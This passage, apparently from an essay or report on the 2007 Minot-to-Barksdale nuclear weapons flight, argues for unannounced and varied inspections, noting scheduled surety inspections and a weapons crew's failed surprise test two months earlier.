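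Inspectors should therefore vary what they look for and arrive unannounced. Before 2007 the Air Force scheduled nuclear surety inspections up to 18 months ahead, which let commanders prepare and put forward their best people. Minot had passed six since 1996. In June 2007, two months before the flight to Barksdale, a two-person weapons crew failed a surprise test by local evaluators on opening a shelter and checking missiles. One of them, a sergeant, did the same job on the day the warheads left the shelter. The failed test was the only sign of a trend that Raaberg found in the records.
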